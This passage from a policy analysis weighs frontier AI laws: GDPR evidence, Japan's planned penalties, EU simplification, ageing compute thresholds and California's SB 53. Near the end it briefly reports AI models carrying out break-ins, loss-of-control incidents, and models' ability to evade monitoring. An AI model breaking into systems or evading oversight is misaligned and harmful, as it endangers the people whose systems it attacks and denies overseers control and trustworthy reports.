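The best measurements come from a different law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that after that date, the money European technology start-ups raised and the number of deals they made fell relative to those of American start-ups. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store and found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

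These effects are substantial, but they are a poor guide to what frontier laws would do. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, including a two-person company with one app, whereas a frontier law exempts that company. The studies are more relevant to the EU's rules on high-risk uses of AI, which also apply to many small firms.

The other two premises are weak in most countries, because they have no frontier laboratory to lose and can write laws that also cover foreign models. The threat that developers will withdraw is more realistic, particularly in a small market, where they would lose little revenue by leaving.

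### Can lawmakers set a standard too early?

Critics of early legislation assume that lawmakers will probably choose the wrong measure while the technology is changing, and that a statute is harder to correct than guidance. Europe offers some support for this, because legislators set a date for companies to comply with the AI Act before the technical standards explaining how to do so were finished. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified the Act, states that delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements made compliance "heavier than expected".

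The admission concerns high-risk uses, though. Developers of frontier models had only about three weeks between the release of the Code of Practice and the start of their duties, but the Commission could not fine them for another year.

While legislatures wait, companies write their own frameworks, and lawmakers later treat these as the normal standard, as California and New York did. Instead of waiting, a legislature can pass a law that sets the duty and leaves technical details to officials. Such a law is easier to update but harder for companies to predict, and businesses usually ask for predictability.

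### Do large companies use rules to shut out rivals?

CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in September 2026 to a request by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for looser antitrust rules so that AI companies could work together on safety. Gomez said that a few Silicon Valley companies should not be setting the bar and trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". He called this regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape rules to serve themselves. He was not objecting to a frontier bill. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, made a similar complaint about calls to slow AI development, saying that a slowdown would keep the leaders in first place.

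The same objection applies to a frontier law only if large companies want the law and it burdens their rivals more than it burdens them. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported SB 1047. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed SB 1047, and industry groups with ties to Google and Meta fought New York's RAISE Act, according to the Future of Life Institute.

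The second point depends on whom the law covers. Compliance has fixed costs, so a rule that applies to every company favours big ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found evidence of this among the outside technology suppliers that websites use. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining relative share. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of 2018.

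A revenue threshold has the opposite effect because it puts the fixed costs on the biggest companies, so a proposal to remove thresholds deserves more suspicion than a proposal to regulate. Google told a Japanese government working group in November 2026 that safety standards should apply to all providers, whatever their size or nationality and whether or not they publish their models' weights, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. This would extend the costs to Google's smaller rivals, but it would also address Newsom's complaint that small models can be dangerous, so the proposal alone is not enough to establish Google's motive.

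Gomez's warning is a stronger argument against the antitrust request than against a bill. Competitors can lobby against a bill, but they would have no say in a private agreement among leading developers to slow down, which could protect those developers' positions. Cohere does accept some shared rules, since the European Commission lists it as a signatory of the whole EU Code.

### Does safety regulation encourage people to use AI?

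Supporters of regulation often reply that people will use AI more if they trust it. Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party has adopted this language in its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), where one heading proposes a shift from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust". Caputo and colleagues made a more specific case to Britain, arguing that if the law dealt with safety at the frontier, businesses could build on the most advanced models without worrying about safety themselves.

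This argument holds only if distrust is slowing adoption and the distrust concerns risks that a frontier law reduces. Japan has low adoption and worried citizens, but that doesn't show that the worry causes the low adoption. The second condition is less likely to hold, because a manager deciding whether to let AI process invoices probably thinks about errors, leaked data and price, and a developer's plan to prevent biological weapons addresses none of these.

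Cyberattacks are an exception, since any business can be a victim and frontier models can help attackers. Even in this case, nobody has shown that a frontier law increased AI use, and the laws are too new for a convincing comparison. Governments have better reasons to pass them than the hope of increasing AI use.

### Japan tried a law without penalties

Japan is the best test so far of promoting AI first and relying on companies to cooperate. Its parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* traces the law to the government's ambition to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country" and says the law deliberately avoids strict rules or penalties that could stifle development.

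The Government of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) mostly places duties on the state. The government must expand shared access to large computers and data sets, train specialists, and write guidelines in line with international norms. A headquarters led by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member, draws up a national AI plan. Businesses "must cooperate" with the government's measures, but the Act sets no punishment for refusing. Article 16 lets officials study cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, then give advice and guidance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* describes the only sanction as "name and shame".

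Lawyers also disagreed about whether the Act applied to foreign companies. The Future of Privacy Forum says in a table that the Act has no reach abroad, while Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that debate in the Diet indicated it should apply to foreign companies. The dispute had little practical effect while the Act carried no penalties.

Officials then tried to use Article 16. Some companies did not cooperate with the government's inquiries, according to a working group outline from 18 November 2026 reported by 日本時事新聞. The outline names neither the companies nor the inquiries, so readers cannot judge how serious the refusals were. But the working group treated them as a reason to legislate.

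In June, before the Hugging Face breach, Japan's government released a draft revision of its AI plan. It had Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when it highlighted the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks in the draft, according to Jiji Press' *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks*.

On 27 November a government panel presented the outline of a bill to amend the Act. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) says it seems aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), which draws on several Japanese and foreign reports, gives these terms:

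- Providers of high-performance AI services with enough users in Japan would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats.
- They would have to tell the government about serious harm, or a concrete risk of it.
- The government could recommend a correction, and order it if the company ignored the recommendation without good reason.
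- Penalties would apply only to companies that defied an order or a demand for information. The newspaper Nikkei reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $627,000), but the official text sets no amount.

The text leaves the deadline for incident reports open but cites two reference points: the 15 days that California usually allows and the 72 hours in the New York and Illinois laws. This is direct evidence that officials in Tokyo consulted American state laws while drafting a national bill. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 2027, so the officials could not study their results.

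Japan plans to tighten the rules for a few powerful AI services while loosening them for ordinary users. In its outline, the working group calls it inappropriate to regulate AI development or use as such, and sees no need to change the policy of encouraging both. A company that only builds someone else's model into its own service would probably not be subject to the new duties. Another government council is discussing how to relax regulations that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

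The duties are still only a proposal. The government plans a public consultation and expects to send the bill to the Diet in 2027.

### Europe relaxed its rules on uses, and California planned a public computer

The EU has moved in a similar direction from a much stricter starting point. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules on high-risk uses were due to apply.

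Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes eight main changes to the Act. Legislators delayed the rules for uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts or toys to August 2028. They extended simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees that also meet a limit on turnover or assets. Previously, a company could lose its small-business relief just as it started to expand.

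Legislators also expanded the AI Act to ban AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and to give the EU's AI Office clearer powers to inspect companies and demand information. None of the eight changes Orrick lists loosens the duties for frontier models, and the Commission gained its power to enforce those duties in August 2026 as planned.

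The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the changes as support for competitiveness. They mostly help to build a domestic AI industry and widen the use of AI, and European legislators evidently did not think either aim required weakening the frontier rules.

California's SB 53 combined new duties with help for AI researchers. The public computing cluster CalCompute would support both AI research and safety testing, according to the California State Assembly. According to a California Legislature analysis, the law creates a consortium to design a framework for the cluster, so it does not itself provide computers.

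CalCompute, Japan's shared facilities, and the data centre and start-up measures in South Korea's Act could help universities and start-ups that cannot afford large amounts of computing power. Such measures widen support for a bill by giving these groups something to gain from it, but they do not reduce a frontier developer's compliance costs or show that the bill's safety duties are harmless to innovation.

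### Safety institutes and research funding

Some governments spend money on safety where others impose duties. Canada's latest national strategy gave its AI Safety Institute $50 million, CityNews reports. In Japan, a subcommittee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party wanted the country's institute to match Britain's. Its proposal, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), calls for developers worldwide to commission the institute to test frontier models before release.

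An institute can develop expertise that a regulator would later need, and companies may trust it more readily than an authority that can fine them. But it depends on their consent, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of British testing before release, while companies refused some of Japan's voluntary inquiries. The new Japanese plan would expand the institute's legal role, so officials there now seem to see an institute as part of a regulatory system rather than a replacement for one.

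Canada and Germany are also funding research. In September 2026 they announced up to $300 million for LawZero, the non-profit Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. Its main project, Scientist AI, aims to build a new kind of system that is trustworthy from the start.

The money also serves industrial policy. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said his country's AI alliance with Canada was "very much" about avoiding dependence on the United States and China. If LawZero's methods work, other developers might adopt them. Until then, the grant gives neither government information about the models its citizens already use or power over those models.

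Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed an international "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulation and relies on national authorities to carry out its recommendations. A similar board for AI would have little to coordinate in a country with no authority over frontier developers.

### Could a country just rely on foreign rules?

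A country without frontier developers has an obvious reason not to legislate. If California and the EU make OpenAI's models safer, Canadians and Australians benefit too, and their governments avoid the work of writing and enforcing a law. This free-rider argument holds only if companies apply the foreign rules worldwide and a domestic law would add little.

The first condition is plausible for safety frameworks, since safeguards added during training go wherever the model goes. Companies also prefer to do the work once. Anthropic asked the Japanese working group for a system in which one model evaluation and one report would count in many countries. According to 日本時事新聞, it also wanted credit for reports it files under the Hiroshima AI Process, a scheme the G7 started.

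That request also implies that companies do not yet have a single system. A developer can publish one framework while giving different governments different amounts of information and access. A shared framework may also result mostly from the Seoul commitments rather than from any foreign law.

Many signatories of the EU's Code are smaller European companies to which the safety chapter does not apply, since the European Commission says it concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code restricted innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach", and no Chinese company was among the first signatories, according to TechInformed.

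The AI Act still binds these companies in Europe, but a country whose businesses rely heavily on Chinese models has less reason to assume that European rules protect it, especially if a developer keeps a model out of Europe.

The second condition is much weaker, because a domestic law gives a government three things that foreign laws do not.

SB 53 requires developers to send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. If a covered model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 60 people in Osaka, the developer would have to tell California within 15 days, but the law would not require it to tell the Japanese government. The developer would probably contact Tokyo anyway after a disaster on that scale. It would have less reason to tell Tokyo about stolen weights or a near miss, though a government could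 use those warnings to prevent a disaster.

In its evidence to the Japanese working group, Google asked that any Japanese reporting rule be limited to incidents that had actually caused serious harm in Japan. If every country accepted such a limit, a serious incident in one country would give the others no right to a report.

Anyone can read a published framework, but the EU's AI Office also receives the unredacted version. Japan's experience suggests that non-binding requests for more information do not always work.

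California's attorney general can seek penalties for a false statement about catastrophic risk or a broken safety promise. A Canadian minister who discovered the same violation could pass the evidence to California but would have to rely on the state to act.

A country that relies on rules made elsewhere also has to accept changes to them. Congress could override SB 53 without consulting Canada, and European legislators changed the AI Act in 2026 without asking the non-EU countries that benefit from it.

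Domestic companies may also object to free riding. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, told the working group that rules that didn't cover foreign services would put most of the burden on companies in Japan. Members of the group had raised the same concern at their first meeting in October, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The outline therefore covered foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan. It also included a commitment to align Japan's rules with those of other countries so that global companies would not have to duplicate their work.

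A country may therefore have a cheaper option than free riding or writing a full frontier law. It could accept the framework and test results a developer has prepared for California or the EU, then require the developer to report incidents and answer questions. The developer would do little extra work, and the government would gain the information it lacks. A small country would still find it hard to punish a company with no staff or assets there.

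### Pressure from Washington

Most developers that a foreign frontier law would cover are American, so foreign governments also have to consider how the United States will react. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU's Code. Meta's refusal shows that companies could decline, but Bertuzzi also reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, which put some pressure on companies to sign.

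In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. A government considering a frontier safety law could reasonably wonder whether it would face similar threats, although Trump was not talking about such laws.

The EU's simplification of its AI rules does not look like a concession to Washington, though American pressure may have affected the timing or the mood. According to the Council of the EU, European leaders began the wider campaign to simplify regulation in October 2024, before Trump won the election, in response to reports on Europe's economy by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. American pressure also does not explain what legislators chose to change, since they kept the frontier duties, which fall mainly on American companies, and delayed rules that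 also burden European ones.

Japan plans to regulate American AI services even though it depends on the United States for its defence. Its proposal is cautious, since penalties would come only after a company had defied the government, and the possible fine is small for a frontier developer. That caution could reflect fear of Washington, but Japan's long preference for guidance over punishment explains it just as well. The bill has yet to reach the Diet, so American objections could still affect it. If the final version exempts foreign services or drops the penalties, the working group's records will show that officials had wanted to cover those services and to include penalties.

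## What happens when a copied rule ages or cannot be enforced?

A legislature that copies a number from a foreign law also adopts the technical assumptions behind it. The threshold of 10^26 operations, which began in Biden's 2023 order, now appears in three American state laws, a House bill and a Korean decree. In the three years since that order, developers have learned to build much better models with the same amount of computation.

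### What the threshold was meant to measure

Legislators wanted to regulate dangerous abilities but could not measure them in advance, so they used compute as a proxy. For years, developers had built better models by using more compute, and the gains were so regular that researchers called the pattern "scaling laws", as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains. High compute use therefore indicated a capable model and also a rich company, since few others could afford it.

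The 2024 study *Training Compute Thresholds* treats the threshold as an initial filter for picking out models to examine more closely. In California, however, a model below the threshold does not count as a frontier model, so nobody has to examine it further.

The link between compute and capability weakened in 2025. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI estimates that it used less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer gives two reasons. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year, and a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them. Researchers had also found ways to get more performance from the same amount of compute, and these methods will remain available after more chips end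 the shortage.

Anthropic's models were below the threshold too. In early 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In the same statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reposted, Anthropic said that future models would be much bigger. But in December 2026 Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had still used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

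That last point weakens one of the original arguments for using compute as the threshold, which was that outsiders can check it. A regulator who relied on published estimates would have put some Claude models on the wrong side of the threshold.

### How fast does a compute threshold age?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed AI models and the tests used to compare them on a single scale of ability and difficulty. This let them estimate how quickly algorithms improve, meaning how much less computation a developer needs each year to reach the same ability. Their estimate is about sixfold. If a certain ability took 10^26 operations at the start, then after *t* years it takes

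C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t.

The table also gives a slower, threefold rate, because Ho and colleagues' estimate is higher than those in earlier research.

| Years later | Compute for the same ability, at sixfold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

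The computation needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months if it shrinks sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it shrinks threefold. Biden's order is now just over three years old, so by the faster estimate a developer could match a 10^26 model from that time with less than a two-hundredth of the computation.

These are averages, and not every developer can use the best methods, since leading laboratories keep many of them secret. The rate may also have changed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the previous four years. Tests of the models' abilities did not show an equal acceleration, and researchers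 disagree about why.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train models with 10^26 operations, and some of those models will no longer be unusual. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that thresholds can cover too much or too little, and recommends that regulators review them at least once a year. The same law can make both errors, covering an ordinary large model while missing a more dangerous small one.

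Which error matters more depends on what legislators fear. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as methods improve, because the ability is just as dangerous in a model trained with less compute. If they mainly fear abilities that nobody has seen before, they need to cover only the newest models, and the threshold could rise with the compute those models use. California's definition of catastrophic risk fits the first fear better because it uses fixed numbers of casualties. Kaplan's disclosure is a problem for both approaches, since some models below the threshold were also among the most advanced.

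### Who escapes the law?

Under SB 53, a single model trained with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, but the main duties apply only to models above that threshold. A company with one such model and five more efficient models below the threshold would therefore have no specific obligations to the state concerning those five.

Because Kaplan said "most", some Claude models may be above the threshold. If any are, Anthropic is a frontier developer, though the law's main duties do not apply to most of the models it released in 2026. A company with no model above the threshold is exempt from all of SB 53, including its whistleblower rules. It may still publish a safety framework, as Anthropic did before the law required one, but California could not use SB 53 to penalise it for failing to follow that framework.

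There is no evidence that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid regulation, and saving money is reason enough to train efficiently. A company that did want to avoid the law could stop training just short of the threshold.

The next table shows how three laws apply to two invented models. A leading laboratory trains the first with 8 × 10^25 operations. A small company trains the second with 4.6 × 10^23, the three-year figure in the sixfold column.

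| Law | Model at 8 × 10^25 | Model at 4.6 × 10^23 | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model | The legislature, by passing a new law |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Basic duties for general-purpose models; the Commission can designate it for the stricter tier | The Commission |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Outside Article 32 | Outside Article 32 | The government, by amending its decree |

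The EU's rules hold up best because their threshold is lower and the Commission can designate smaller models. Even providers in the lower tier must document the computing resources they used for training, which gives European officials better information than outside estimates.

California's yearly review produces only advice. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If legislators passed them that autumn and the new law took effect in January 2028, the recommended compute threshold would already be a year old. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, developers would by then need only a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability.

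Korea can move faster. Its ministry presented the draft decree in September 2025, and the decree took effect in January 2026. But officials who chose 10^26 because they wanted a light rule have little reason to lower it. Korea's figure would also stay the same if California changed its own.

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the compute threshold, so covering efficient models would take another act of Congress.

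### Would another measure work better?

Anthropic's draft federal bill still uses a compute threshold but lowers it to 10^25 operations. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected in October that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. His objection has some basis. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 2.8 million hours to reach the threshold. If chips ran at half that speed and rented for an assumed $2 an hour, the run would cost about $11 million, which many start-ups could afford. Legislators could spare start-ups by adding a test of company size, but the bill would then miss any start-up whose model was dangerous.

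Revenue is easy to audit, and better algorithms don't make a revenue threshold obsolete. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. Without a compute test, the threshold would cover supermarkets, and it can miss a developer like DeepSeek.

A threshold based on AI spending covers laboratories that have raised billions but earned little. But if it counts the cost of a single model, it becomes outdated in the same way as a compute threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars, would have fallen below both the $100 million threshold and the compute threshold in SB 1047. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem by counting a developer's total AI spending over three years. Companies could still dispute which salaries and data centres count as AI development, and a foreign developer's accounts may be hard to check.

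Another option is to adjust compute for better methods. Researchers call the result effective compute. The small company's model in the table used 4.6 × 10^23 operations, and multiplying that by 216 would give an effective compute of about 10^26. The regulator would need an agreed rate of improvement. A general average would be wrong for many developers, and those with the best methods would have a reason to hide them.

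In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss. Laboratories would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of ability, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

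A limit on loss could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may create its own safety problems. Companies calculate loss on different data, so a statute could not set one figure for all of them.

Anthropic would rather combine several measurements: what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is already done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratory. This approach comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but it loses the main advantage of measuring compute, which is that it can be done before a model exists. A statute that named a specific benchmark would also soon need amending because, as Ho and colleagues note, most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months.

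The most workable arrangement is probably a low compute threshold that triggers testing, with heavier duties depending on the results. A company with a harmless model would then pay for a test instead of a full compliance programme. The EU's system partly works this way, since a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute would lead one to expect, but the system also needs people who can judge that argument.

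### What did SB 53's first year show?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, noted that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official incident reporting system and had put contact details on its website as a stopgap. The guide also advised lawyers to define "discover" themselves, because the law starts the 15-day reporting period at discovery without defining the term. The period may therefore start when an engineer notices strange behaviour or when a manager confirms the cause, possibly weeks later.

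In November the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to carry out SB 53. It describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the missing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose them, while public bodies check what they say. The approach comes from the report of Newsom's working group, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

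So far California has done more to trust AI companies than to verify what they do. Ten months after the law took effect, Singer and colleagues were still advising on which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They expect these early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also say California needs a stronger supply of evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement by AI.

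Scott Singer, Ian Klaus and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-wrote the study and had also worked on the 2025 report, so they were assessing an approach they had helped design. Their view that SB 53 is a "critical first step" is therefore less persuasive than their list of what it lacks.

In 2026, break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models drew attention to SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked them for advice on independent checks of safety frameworks and on a kill switch, two ideas from the bill he had vetoed.

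California found a serious gap in its definition within nine months. New York had already copied the narrow definition into a law that has not yet taken effect. Any other legislature that borrowed the 2025 text would have the same gap and need to amend its own law to close it.

The state has also begun to regulate auditors, through two laws Newsom signed on 9 September. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 makes auditors register from 2029, while SB 813 lets the state give some of them an official credential. Neither law requires any company to hire an auditor, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Newsom's order moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors will have to be independent of the companies they check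 and keep their records for at least ten years.

On 18 November California published its recommendations for new legislation, including emergency powers and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Wiblin, who strongly supports the plan, says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that it would let the state order a model's shutdown and limit how much computing power a company can devote to having AI do AI research. A fixed limit of that kind would age too, since better algorithms would let a company do more research within it each year. Legislators return on 7 December, and none of the plan is law yet.

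Wiblin also reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks. It is unclear whether the suit relies on SB 53, so it does not show that the state can enforce the Act.

### What would an importing country need?

A government first needs a way to receive reports, which costs little. California began by posting contact details on a website. But a 24-hour deadline is of little use unless someone reads the report soon after it arrives and can tell whether it is serious.

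Such people are scarce. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has gone to OpenAI. A small country would have to recruit from the same group of specialists and compete with employers that can pay far more.

Access to models is harder to get from abroad. Under Newsom's order, California is considering placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies. The Malaysian or Canadian government could hardly do this in San Francisco without the company's consent, and Anthropic has already withheld a model from pre-release testing by Britain's institute. A government could instead require a company to hand over the Californian verifiers' reports, provided California's rules allow it. The government would have to rely on the verifiers' judgement, but it could ask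 about risks that matter locally.

Penalties also need to be large enough to matter to a frontier developer. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 53 minutes of revenue, and the maximum fines in South Korea's law and Japan's reported plan are smaller still. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU, grows with the company. But a court can easily collect a fine only where the company has assets, so a small country's stronger threat may be to suspend the service. Suspension would also hurt the people and businesses that use it.

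The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Instead of copying a number, another legislature could apply its own duties to every model on that list. Its law would then cover each model the Commission added, without a new vote. But the country would give up control over whom its law covers, and the law would miss any model whose developer stayed out of Europe.
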